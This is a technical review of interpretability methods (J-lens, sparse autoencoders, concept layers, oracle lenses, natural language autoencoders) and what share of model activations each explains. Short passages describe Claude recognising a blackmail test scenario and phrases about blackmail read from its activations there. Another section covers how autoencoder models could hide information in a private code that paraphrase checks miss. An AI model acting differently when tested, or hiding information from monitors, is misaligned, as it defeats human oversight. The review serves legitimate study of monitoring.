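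They then measured how much of the activation variance the same number of J-lens directions explained at five of the workspace layers. After they subtracted the share explained by random directions, the result was never more than 10%.

The subtraction matters because, in a space of 4,000 dimensions, the best 25 out of 100,000 random directions would capture about 9% of a vector's squared length. The J-lens's total share before subtraction is therefore higher than the published figure. The paper's methods section omits the subtraction and gives J-space's share as at most 10% of the variance.

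Massive activations unrelated to any word might also push the share for J-space toward zero, even if J-space describes the rest of the vector well. The share outside the first principal component would settle this, but Gurnee and colleagues don't report it.

The same paper contains two other percentages that are easy to confuse with this one. Both describe vectors that the researchers constructed from many activations:

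| What the researchers decomposed | J-lens directions used | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on text | About 25 | At most 10% of variance, after subtracting a random control |
| Vectors for single concepts | 16 | Median of 6–7% |
| Probes for unspoken intermediate concepts | 25 | Typically 10–15% |

Each concept vector was the model's activation just before its response to the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, minus the average activation for 100 other concepts. The probe for an intermediate concept such as China was the average activation over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, minus the average over all the intermediate concepts.

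The subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as their grammar and any massive activations that don't depend on the concept. The low share for concept vectors is therefore more surprising than the low share for activations. Even the part of an activation that distinguishes one concept from others lies mostly outside J-space.

The paper doesn't describe a random control for the concept vectors and probes. The best 16 of 100,000 random directions would capture about 6% of a vector in 4,000 dimensions and about 3% in 8,000 dimensions. The size of Claude Sonnet 4.5's residual stream isn't public, so we can't say how far 6–7% exceeds chance. The swap experiments are better evidence that this part of the vector is special, because swapping it changed the model's answer far more often than swapping the remainder did.

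Later work has mixed up these figures. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives 6–7% as J-space's share of activation variance. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity of J-space at "a few dozen concepts" and its share of the model's "overall activity" at under a tenth. But the study counted directions, and several directions may represent one concept. The "activity" is variance in the residual stream, which doesn't measure how much computation the model does.

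### A cross-check with sparse autoencoders

Gurnee and colleagues also asked how many SAE features point toward a few vocabulary tokens. They multiplied each feature's direction by the J-lens matrix and the unembedding, which gives every token a score. A feature that represents a nameable concept should give very high scores to a handful of tokens and ordinary scores to the rest.

They measured this with excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised scores, minus 3. They call the excess kurtosis of a feature's scores its lens-kurtosis. Scores that follow a bell curve have an excess kurtosis of 0. If the scores of 9,999 tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and one more token scores 20, the excess kurtosis is about 15.

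One feature had a lens-kurtosis of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features, and its top tokens were "limit" and its variants in several languages. It was active on phrases like "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model wasn't about to output "limit". A feature for the loop variable in code that counts down scored only 0.3, and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation scored 0.5. Their top tokens had no apparent connection to what activated them. Most features have low scores, and the lowest-scoring ones mainly track syntax and formatting.

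A high score can also come from a feature that makes the model say a particular word next. The researchers classed a feature as an output feature if, when it was most active, the next token was among the feature's top ten lens tokens more than 10% of the time. With output features excluded, the share of the SAE's features above the cutoff peaked at about 15%, in the workspace layers. These features were active more strongly than average and, in the later workspace layers, less often.

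The 15% is a share of the features in a dictionary, so it can't be compared directly with a share of variance. It also depends on the cutoff and the SAE, and Paulo and Belrose found that two SAE training runs can produce largely different features. The cross-check also depends on the J-lens. A feature for a concept with no single-token name may score low even if people could easily name the concept.

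For features with a high score, the J-lens provides a label that doesn't depend on reading example texts. One feature was most active on technical prose about subjects like neutron capture and the Hubble constant, which suggests a label like "technical writing". But its top J-lens tokens were words like "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature was also active on an artificial blackmail scenario that Anthropic uses to test its models. When the researchers suppressed it there, the number of runs in which the model's output identified the scenario as a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. This supports the J-lens label over the one the examples suggest.

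### How many words fit at once

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an occupancy of 25 means that the model can keep 25 separate ideas in J-space. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at every comma. They counted a word from the list as present if it was among the top 25 tokens at any workspace layer.

When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any given comma, however long the list became, and only one or two were present at a single layer. With related words, many more were present. After the model had read only "shark", its J-lens readout already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within the first few words of a list from one category, nearly all 80 words were present, including those the model hadn't read yet.

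The readout included words the model hadn't seen, so it can't have been recalling them from the list. The researchers conclude that the model represented the shared category using the J-lens directions of words in that category. When the list switched from animals to colours, the readout was mostly colours after a single colour word. In lists made of four 20-word blocks, words from one block stayed in the readout until the next block began and disappeared soon afterwards.

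The model can still have access to the other words when the count for unrelated words is low, because attention can retrieve information from any earlier position. The activations at each comma therefore don't need to hold the whole list.

How many concepts can be present at once also seems to depend on what the model is doing with them. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence while the prompt told it to concentrate on two things. When both were categories, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, words from the second appeared at 46% of the tokens where words from the first did, close to the 53% in a control. When one was a category and the other an arithmetic problem, the overlap between the category's words and the problem's answer was 9%, compared with 29% in the control.

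### Concepts without a token of their own

The J-lens can only name concepts that have a single-token name in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to notice that they belong together. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens recovered intermediate concepts well when their names were single tokens, but its success fell sharply as the names grew longer.

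Changing how the derivatives are calculated doesn't solve this problem. The R-lens, for example, uses different rules in the backward passes, which can change which directions stand out, especially in early layers. But it keeps the same vocabulary, according to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026). Researchers have therefore started to derive directions for whole words and phrases. At a fixed k, adding these to the list can only enlarge J-space, so the share for single tokens understates what a list with longer names could explain.

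A longer list wouldn't show how the concepts relate. For example, a readout of "user", "model" and "deceive" doesn't show who plans to deceive whom. Dawlah and colleagues found that simple classifiers could identify who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full activations of three open models, but only slightly better than chance from the J-space part. This information, which people can easily put into words, is in the part of the activation that the J-lens leaves out.

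## Coverage by named concepts, phrases and written descriptions

SAEs often explain more than 90% of an activation's variance, but these scores include every feature, even unnamed ones. Each J-lens direction has a token attached, but together these directions explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. Several studies from 2026 look for something in between, using either named features or human-readable text.

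### Fifteen name features

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measured how far the score falls when only named features count. The experiment tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which the model reads a sentence like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". All the prompts followed this template, with 16 possible names, seven places and seven objects.

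To find where the model computes the answer, Munigety copied activations between prompts with different names. Copying the output of one attention head in layer 9 alone restored the original answer. Munigety therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at the final token in layer 9, using 2,000 of these prompts. On an average prompt, about 87 of the SAE's 1,024 features were active.

Munigety then rebuilt the activations for 500 new prompts from only some of the features. The single most active feature on each prompt explained 25% of the variance, the ten most active 84%, the twenty most active 95%, and the full SAE 99.7%. Next, Munigety used only features from a set of fifteen chosen for their meaning. Each is much more active when a particular name is the answer than when that name is the giver. The best of these explained 3.4%, the best ten 21.2%, and all fifteen 30.7%.

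The two curves differ largely because choosing by size picks new features for every prompt, while choosing by meaning uses the same fifteen throughout. When the answer is "Mary", the feature for "Sid" contributes almost nothing. Probably only one or two of the fifteen matter on any one prompt, so it is fairer to compare their 30.7% with the 25% from the single most active feature. This would also explain why each extra name feature adds a steady two points or so, since it mainly helps on prompts where that name is the answer. The curve for features chosen by size flattens because each extra feature is weaker than the last.

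Munigety concludes that the name features describe only about a third of what the activation encodes. But the other two thirds may include plenty that people could name, because Munigety only looked for features specific to one of the 16 names. With eight new names, different features in the same SAE were active instead, including one that was the strongest for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. Other features may represent the places and objects. The 99.7% is also unusually high, because prompts this similar leave much less to reconstruct than ordinary text does. The formula uses the variance of the error, so it leaves out any error that is the same on every prompt.

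The name features also mattered less to the model's answers than they appeared to. Removing one lowered the model's preference for its name by an average of 0.67 logits (the scores a model gives to possible next tokens), out of a typical margin of about 3.7. With all fifteen removed, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The feature for "Sid" was over 300 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the giver, yet removing it lowered the preference by only 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of only 19, but removing it lowered the preference by 1.16. Among the ten most name-specific features, the correlation between this ratio and the effect of removal was −0.56, though ten features are too few for a firm conclusion. On reworded prompts, the features stayed nearly as active, but removing them had less than half the effect.

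### Models with a built-in concept layer

Researchers can avoid naming features afterwards by training a model to use named concepts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in a block of text instead of always predicting the next one. Between its last layer and its unembedding sits a concept layer, which splits the activation h into three parts:

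h = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

The labelled part is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 concepts, mostly topics but also things like tone. To create the labels, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag millions of documents, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus. Steerling was then trained to predict these labels as well as the text. The unlabelled part has three times as many directions, and nobody specifies what they mean. The residual is whatever the other two parts leave out, so the three always add up to h. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts per token.

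The machine-written labels seem reasonable. In one test, people saw lists of words that were unusually common in texts with a given concept and rated how well different labels fit each list, without knowing who had written the labels. The machine-written labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels that other people had written. The test covered only 34 concepts.

Because the unembedding just multiplies h by a matrix, every logit also splits exactly into a labelled, an unlabelled and a residual term. Madsen and colleagues use the sizes of these terms to calculate what they call the concept contribution:

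concept contribution = (|labelled| + |unlabelled|) / (|labelled| + |unlabelled| + |residual|)

Steerling-8B's concept contribution averages 87.6%. This is a share of the logits, so it can't be compared with a share of activation variance. It also includes the unlabelled concepts. If the labelled, unlabelled and residual terms are 1, 6 and 1, the concept contribution is 7/8, or 87.5%, although the labelled concepts supply only 1/8 of the total. Because the measure uses absolute values, it also counts concept terms that cancel out. Terms of 5, −5 and 1 give a contribution of 91%, although the whole logit comes from the residual. The 87.6% therefore doesn't measure how much of the prediction the 33,732 named concepts account for.

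During development, Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual. This raised the concept contribution to 100% by definition, but it hurt the model's performance so much that they put the residual back. The residual therefore carried useful information that the more than 130,000 concepts did not capture.

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Steerling-8B's developers trained smaller models with and without it at a range of compute budgets. They describe the reduction as small and constant across scales. The smallest models make this hard to judge, because the concept layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling-8B. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Those models also differ in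 their data and design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer.

### Directions for words and phrases

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also introduces the template lens, which uses examples to find directions for longer words like "photosynthesis". For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that never use the word and end just where it would naturally come next. The researchers average the model's activations at the ends of these passages, subtract the average for all the words, and multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix. The last step gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The result is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to produce the word from contexts where it isn't.

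On the multi-step questions where the J-lens failed on longer names, the template lens found unspoken concepts with four-token names about as well as those with one-token names. Its directions also work for interventions. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". After the researchers swapped the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", it answered "German".

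Like the tuned lens, the template lens learns to predict the output, so in early layers it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate step. A few words appear at the top of the readout on many unrelated texts, and the researchers delete them from the word list. Each word takes a few hundred forward passes, and someone has to choose the list in advance, which isn't practical for long phrases.

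The oracle lens generates its own phrases to describe an activation, so it doesn't need a list. Gurnee and colleagues first trained a model, the reconstructor, on template-lens directions to turn any phrase into a direction, and then froze it. A second model, the oracle, takes an activation and generates several short phrases. The reconstructor turns each phrase into a direction, and a least-squares fit finds the combination of directions, with no negative weights, that best matches the activation. The oracle is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it when the combination comes close to the original activation.

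On Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance at positions in the assistant's turns. Whitened variance counts every direction equally. Some of the lens's phrases convey much more than single tokens. For example, at the sign-off of an email in the blackmail scenario, the oracle produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and".

The 31% for phrases and the J-lens figure of at most 10% for tokens are not directly comparable, so they don't show that phrases explain three times as much as tokens. The J-lens figure comes from another model, uses ordinary variance, and excludes what random directions would explain, while the 31% has no random control subtracted. The 31% is still a lot, because ten directions chosen in advance would explain well under 1% of the whitened variance in a space of several thousand dimensions. But some of it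 may arise because the oracle can pick new phrases for every activation.

### Turning an activation into a paragraph and back

The highest published figures for readable text come from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA uses two language models rather than a dictionary. The verbaliser describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Nobody knows for certain what an activation encodes, so Anthropic judges a description by how accurately the reconstructor recovers the activation from it.

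Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser gets a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's activation after reading the description differs from the original because it belongs to a prompt with a description inside. A learned matrix and a constant vector convert it into an estimate of the original.

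Untrained verbalisers write nonsense, since they have never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbaliser and the reconstructor on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This alone gives an explained variance of about 30–40%. The verbaliser then samples descriptions of each activation and receives a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. A penalty helps keep the text readable. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

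The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explain 60–80% of the variance. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the variance explained by an NLA rose from 38% to 71% in a day and a half of training on 16 high-end GPUs. All these scores measure variance around the average activation, after every activation is rescaled to the same length. The rescaling reduces the influence of massive activations, but a direction that most activations share could still account for much of the variance.

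A description that yields an explained variance of 70% may state less than 70% of what the activation encodes, because the reconstructor is a language model and can fill in a lot that nobody wrote down. Given a description of a text as a formal chronicle of Korean history that breaks off in the middle of a name, it can produce an activation typical of such texts, including features of grammar and style that the description doesn't mention. Descriptions can also be up to about 500 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a description of that length can hold up to 8,300 bits, far more than a list of 50 SAE features needs, although ordinary English uses only a fraction of that capacity.

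Explaining more variance doesn't guarantee a more useful description. Opus 4.6's NLA explained less variance than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training, but it did best on four of the five tests of whether the descriptions contained information expected in the activations. The models differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

### Whether the descriptions contain a private code

The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code, in which the text carries information that a human reader can't see. This happened in early runs without the training on summaries, when some descriptions turned into garbled text while the explained variance kept rising.

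Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished NLAs by changing the wording of descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. If the information were hidden in the choice or order of words, the score should drop sharply. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French all lowered it only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting the text to two or three sentences or removing contradictory claims lowered the score much more, but these changes also remove ordinary information.

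Another test uses a second reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbaliser, so the two couldn't have learned a shared code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores descriptions with both kinds of reconstructor and also judges each claim separately.

None of the rewording tests can detect a code made of false statements. Suppose the verbaliser names a particular king whenever a text is about Korean history, whether or not the king appears in it. The reconstructor can learn that the name means "Korean history", and paraphrasing or translating the description leaves the name in place. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that such a code could work well. An NLA that started off with implausible claims explained 68% of the variance by the end of training, compared with 70% for a standard one.

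### Whether the descriptions are true

NLAs make many false claims, a problem known as confabulation. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blank and colleagues tested NLAs on Qwen3.6-27B. They found that the descriptions revealed much of the content they were looking for, but nearly every description also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, which a judge can compare with the text itself. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference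 was too noisy to check individual claims. These checks don't cover claims about what the model is thinking, which auditors care about most.

It isn't clear whether training for better reconstruction makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. However, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) retrained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation rose along with explained variance (correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96). This doesn't prove that one causes the other, because anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with explained variance, but it does show that a rise in explained variance is no evidence that the descriptions are becoming more accurate.

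A verbaliser might also score well by inferring the nearby text and paraphrasing it, which would reveal nothing about the model's own processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to 12 models finetuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions contained the word at 14–27% of positions. The verbalisers can't have copied it from the models' replies, though they might sometimes have guessed it from the hints.

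Editing a description gives more direct evidence that it reflects something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description's references to rabbits into references to mice. They then reconstructed an activation from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the original activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme.

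The table compares the main figures. None of them subtracts what random directions or unrelated text would explain.

| What researchers rebuilt the activation from | Model | What the share measures | Baseline for 0% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 SAE features | GPT-2 small | Variance across prompts for one task | Average activation | 99.7% |
| Fifteen name features from that SAE | GPT-2 small | Variance across prompts for one task | Average activation | 30.7% |
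| 33,732 labelled and about 101,000 unlabelled concepts | Steerling-8B | Size of contributions to logits | No contribution from concepts | 87.6% |
| Short phrases (oracle lens) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Whitened variance | Average activation | 31% |
| Written descriptions (NLA) | Three Claude models | Variance after rescaling to equal length | Average activation | 60–80% |
| Written descriptions (NLA) | Gemma-3-27B | Variance after rescaling to equal length | Average activation | 71% |

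## At which layers concept content appears

The share of an activation that a few concepts explain depends heavily on the layer, and the main measures vary differently across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, a fixed number of SAE features leaves the least variance unexplained at the first layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens detects almost nothing in the early layers, and abstract concepts first appear about a third of the way through the model. These results come from different models, but both could hold in a single model because the two methods measure different things.

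### Locating the workspace layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Layers are numbered by percentage depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. "Workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when many parts of the brain have access to it at once. The paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

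The researchers first compared the J-lens directions at different layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA). They chose CKA because a layer might rotate the tokens' directions while keeping the relationships between them. It measures how similar the tokens' directions are to each other within each layer, then compares those similarities across layers. Suppose "red" and "blue" are 30 degrees apart at one layer, and "seven" is at right angles to both. If the same holds at another layer, the two layers match perfectly, even if all three directions have moved. Comparing every pair of layers gives a matrix with three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle stretch, and a few layers at the end.

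Four statistics measure differences between the blocks. Next-token accuracy is how often the top J-lens tokens include the one the model is about to predict. Excess kurtosis, the only one of the four that measures anything like sparsity, is high when a few tokens score far above the rest of the vocabulary. The researchers also used it on SAE features.

The third statistic, persistence, is how often the same token tops the readout at two nearby positions. A token that names the paragraph's topic should stay on top for a while, but a guess at the next word should change with every word. Common tokens repeat by chance, so the researchers compare this rate with the rate for shuffled positions. For example, a token that tops 20% of all readouts will be on top at both of two random positions 4% of the time.

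The last statistic, effective dimension, is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the token directions. If this fraction is tiny, all the token scores depend on only a few numbers, so the readout can't distinguish many concepts.

| Statistic | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Low, rising slowly | Jumps |
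| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence | Near chance | High | Falls back toward chance |
| Effective dimension | Small | Much larger | Rises again |

From these results, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the workspace starts at about layer 38 and ends at about layer 92. The sampled layers are about 4 percentage points apart, so the boundaries can't be more precise than that. This spacing also makes the changes look more sudden than they are, and in some models the transition is more gradual.

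In one example, the model copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven" in successively later layers. In the final layers it switched to "edly", the next token.

The upper boundary is less clear than the lower one. The researchers chose it after looking at the statistics, and they acknowledge that they have no principled definition separating workspace content from preparation for the next token. Next-token predictions sometimes appear inside the middle band too.

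### Whether the early layers are really empty

The four statistics and the similarity matrix all depend on the J-lens. If the lens didn't work in early layers, all five would probably look much as they do now, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues raise this problem themselves. The early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form the lens can't read.

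The second possibility is plausible for two reasons. The J-lens relates each layer to the end of the model, and the early layers are furthest from the end. Ostrow and colleagues also showed that averaging over contexts can cancel real effects, and such cancellation could explain why the early token directions occupy so few dimensions.

From about layer 38 to layer 58, the J-lens often reveals concepts that the logit lens misses. The logit lens begins to show useful intermediate concepts only at around layer 62, so a researcher using it alone would have put the start of concept content there instead of at about layer 38, where Gurnee and colleagues put it. A better lens than theirs might move the start earlier still.

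An activation can also contain information about a property when the word for that property is missing from the readout. The researchers built a probe for verb tense and removed its J-space component. In the workspace layers, past-tense sentences raised the remaining probe's output by about six standard deviations, yet the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the activation contains no information about the property.

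### A test that doesn't need the lens

To check the lower boundary in another way, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model words that were halfway between two meanings. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the embedding of the country's name with a mixture:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings of two countries, and α goes from 0 (purely country B) to 1 (purely country A). They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from B toward A:

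share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

where h(α) is the activation at the position of the mixed word. The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. At the embedding it simply equals α, so an input that is 30% A has a share of 0.3.

In the early layers, the share still rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some threshold value of α. This calculation uses only the model's activations, so a faulty lens can't have produced the result.

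The researchers also measured the transition width, the change in α needed for the share to go from 10% to 90%. The width would be 0.8 if the share always equaled α, and 0 if the share jumped from 0% to 100% at a single value of α. It fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, and was somewhat smaller for the part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens directions than for the part outside J-space.

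An average share of 0.5 could mean that every activation was halfway between the two countries, or that half of them were at each end. To find out which, the researchers took the most ambiguous mixture for each pair and looked at its sentences individually. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. Around the middle of the model, the shares for the J-space part had mostly moved to one country or the other, while many of those for the rest of the activation were still near 0.5. In later layers, the shares for both parts had split between the two countries.

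This supports the idea that something changes near layer 38, though the change looks more like the end of a gradual process than a sudden event. The sharpening starts at about layer 21, where the J-lens statistics are still close to zero. If each layer made the response slightly steeper, a sharp switch would develop without any single layer causing it. Mixed embeddings also never occur in ordinary text, so the layers may just be pulling an unfamiliar input toward a familiar one. Gurnee and colleagues compare their result with that of Janiak and colleagues, who had earlier found stable regions with sharp boundaries in the middle layers of other models.

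When the experiment's input was unambiguous, the country's name began to appear in the J-lens readout after only a few layers, well before layer 38. The lens can therefore detect at least some content in early layers, although the identity of the current word is probably the easiest content to find there.

### Why early layers are the easiest to rebuild

SAEs show almost the opposite pattern. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used publicly released SAEs for the residual stream after each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, and the paper used the version at each layer whose average number of active features was closest to 100. The prompts included two-digit sums, true-or-false logic and multiple-choice science questions. The share of the variance explained by these roughly 100 active features was highest after the first layer (layer 0), at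 94%, and lowest after layer 22, 88% of the way through the model, at 47%.

The dictionary size and the number of active features were about the same at every layer, so neither explains the gap. A more likely reason is that early activations are simpler. After one layer, the residual stream still mostly represents the current token. In the prompt "Compute: 47 + 63 =", the embedding of the equals sign is the same whatever the two numbers are. By the later layers, the activation at the equals sign must differ between sums, because the model predicts the answer from it.

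A small calculation shows how quickly this makes reconstruction harder. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tokens and 1,000 possible topics:

- If the activation depends only on the token, 1,000 features can rebuild it perfectly with one active at a time.
- If it is the sum of a token vector and a topic vector, 2,000 features are enough, with two active at a time.
- If every combination of token and topic has its own unrelated vector, rebuilding each one with a single feature takes a million features.

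Real activations probably fall between the last two cases. An SAE of fixed size will usually do worse as more of the activation depends on context, even if the added information is what people would call a concept.

Features in early layers can also be easy to name. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that many SAE features in Gemma-2-2B's early layers correspond to a single token. A label such as "the word Switzerland" fits such a feature almost perfectly. An early layer can therefore do well on both reconstruction and naming even though its features describe little more than which words are in the text.

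The 53% comes from SAEs trained on general text and tested on a few narrow kinds of prompt, so it doesn't mean that SAEs miss half of what happens in late layers in general. Munigety's SAE for GPT-2 small, trained on prompts from a single task, explained 99.7% of the variance at layer 9 of 12. Massive activations also complicate comparisons between layers, since the first principal component's share of the variance can change from 5% to over 90% within a few layers.

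### How the features change with depth

Sun and colleagues studied what kind of information layers contain, which reconstruction scores don't show. They looked at dense features in Gemma-2-2B, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. To find position features, they measured how well each feature's direction tracked the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They counted a rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 as a match.

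Features that track sentences and paragraphs were common only before layer 10, while features for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. Part-of-speech features were also mostly in early layers. The context-binding pairs that most reliably changed the topic of the model's text were in layers 12 to 17. The share of dense features in the dictionary then stayed roughly constant until the last two layers, where it rose as features that act on the output appeared.

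Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces that the dense features span at different layers, using the angle between them. The angle is near 0 degrees if two subspaces overlap almost completely and near 90 degrees if they have little in common. Three groups of layers stood out: 0 to 4, 10 to 22, and the last few. The middle group runs from about 40% to 88% of the way through the model, close to the 38% to 92% range in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

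The match is interesting because this analysis doesn't involve the J-lens. But it covers only features active on more than 20% of tokens. Sun and colleagues chose that cutoff because it made the pattern clearer, though the groups were still visible at 10%. Information present on so many tokens is also very different from the handful of specific concepts in a J-lens readout. The similar boundaries suggest that both models change how they process text at similar depths, but not that the two methods have found the same content.

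The idea that middle layers represent more abstract properties predates both studies. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied the MLP neurons of seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a property was present from a limited number of neurons. Sparsity here means that a few neurons are enough to detect a property. How many properties it takes to rebuild an activation is a separate question. Early layers tended to represent properties such as particular word combinations with several neurons that also responded to other things. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text was in French. A probe can show that this information is available, but not that the model uses it.

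All these descriptions are averages over many tokens, and a single feature may be active at different layers for different tokens. Lawson and colleagues measured this with their multi-layer SAEs and found that, in their models, the variance of a feature's layer across tokens was about a hundred times the variance for a single token. A feature active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another would have a variance of 0 for each token but 9 across the two.

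One possible explanation was that the same information is stored along different directions at different layers, so a single dictionary direction can't represent it at all of them. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by applying the tuned lens to the activations first, but the results were similar. Features tended to stay active over more layers in larger models. "Topics appear in the middle layers" is therefore a reasonable generalisation, but it can't be used to predict the layer at which a particular topic will appear in a particular sentence.

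### The geometry of feature sets

Li and colleagues asked how the features of a layer are arranged relative to each other. They treated each SAE direction as a point, so a dictionary of 16,000 features becomes a cloud of 16,000 points, and computed the cloud's variance along each of its principal components. If the points were spread evenly in all directions, these variances would be nearly equal. Instead, they fell off roughly as a power law:

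variance of component i ∝ i^(−s)

A larger s means the features are more concentrated along a few directions. Fitting the 100 largest components gave an s of 0.24 at layer 0, 0.47 at layer 12 and 0.25 at layer 24. With these fits, the first component would have about 9 times the variance of the hundredth at layer 12, and about 3 times at the other two layers.

Li and colleagues cautiously suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions to represent abstract concepts more efficiently. A simpler possibility is that related features point in similar directions. At layer 12, features that tend to be active in the same documents also tend to point in similar directions. Sorting the features into two groups by when they are active separates code and mathematics features from English prose features, and the two groups occupy different regions of the space. The link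 between being active together and pointing in similar directions is weaker at layer 0.

The activations themselves show a similar change. If a model stores the relation between a country and its capital as a fixed step, the step from Austria to Vienna should match the one from Switzerland to Bern. Li and colleagues found a poor match at layer 0, largely because the main direction of variation tracked word length. The steps matched much better after they removed such directions. Different relations were also easier to separate at layer 12, where word length and other surface properties presumably interfere less.

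These results can be consistent with the effective dimension of the J-lens, which is low in early layers and higher in the middle, because the two calculations use different sets of directions. SAE directions depend on what the activations at a layer contain, while J-lens directions depend on how later layers respond to changes in those activations. A layer could therefore contain widely spread features even if its J-lens directions lie mostly in a few dimensions.

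### Which layer claims agree

The table puts the measurements on one scale, with the first layer at 0% and the last at 100%.

| Measurement | Model | What "sparse" refers to | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens readouts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A few tokens score far above the rest | Persistent abstract content from 38% to 92% |
| Mixed embeddings | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nothing | Response sharpens from about 21% to 42% |
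| SAE reconstruction | Gemma-2-2B | About 100 of 16,000 features active | Unexplained variance of 6% at 0% and 53% at 88% |
| Dense features | Gemma-2-2B | Nothing, since these features are often active | Similar subspaces from 40% to 88% |
| Spread of SAE directions | Gemma-2-2B | The SAE's training, not the measurement | More concentrated at 48% than at either end |
| Neuron probes | Seven models | Few neurons needed to detect a property | Broader properties in middle layers |

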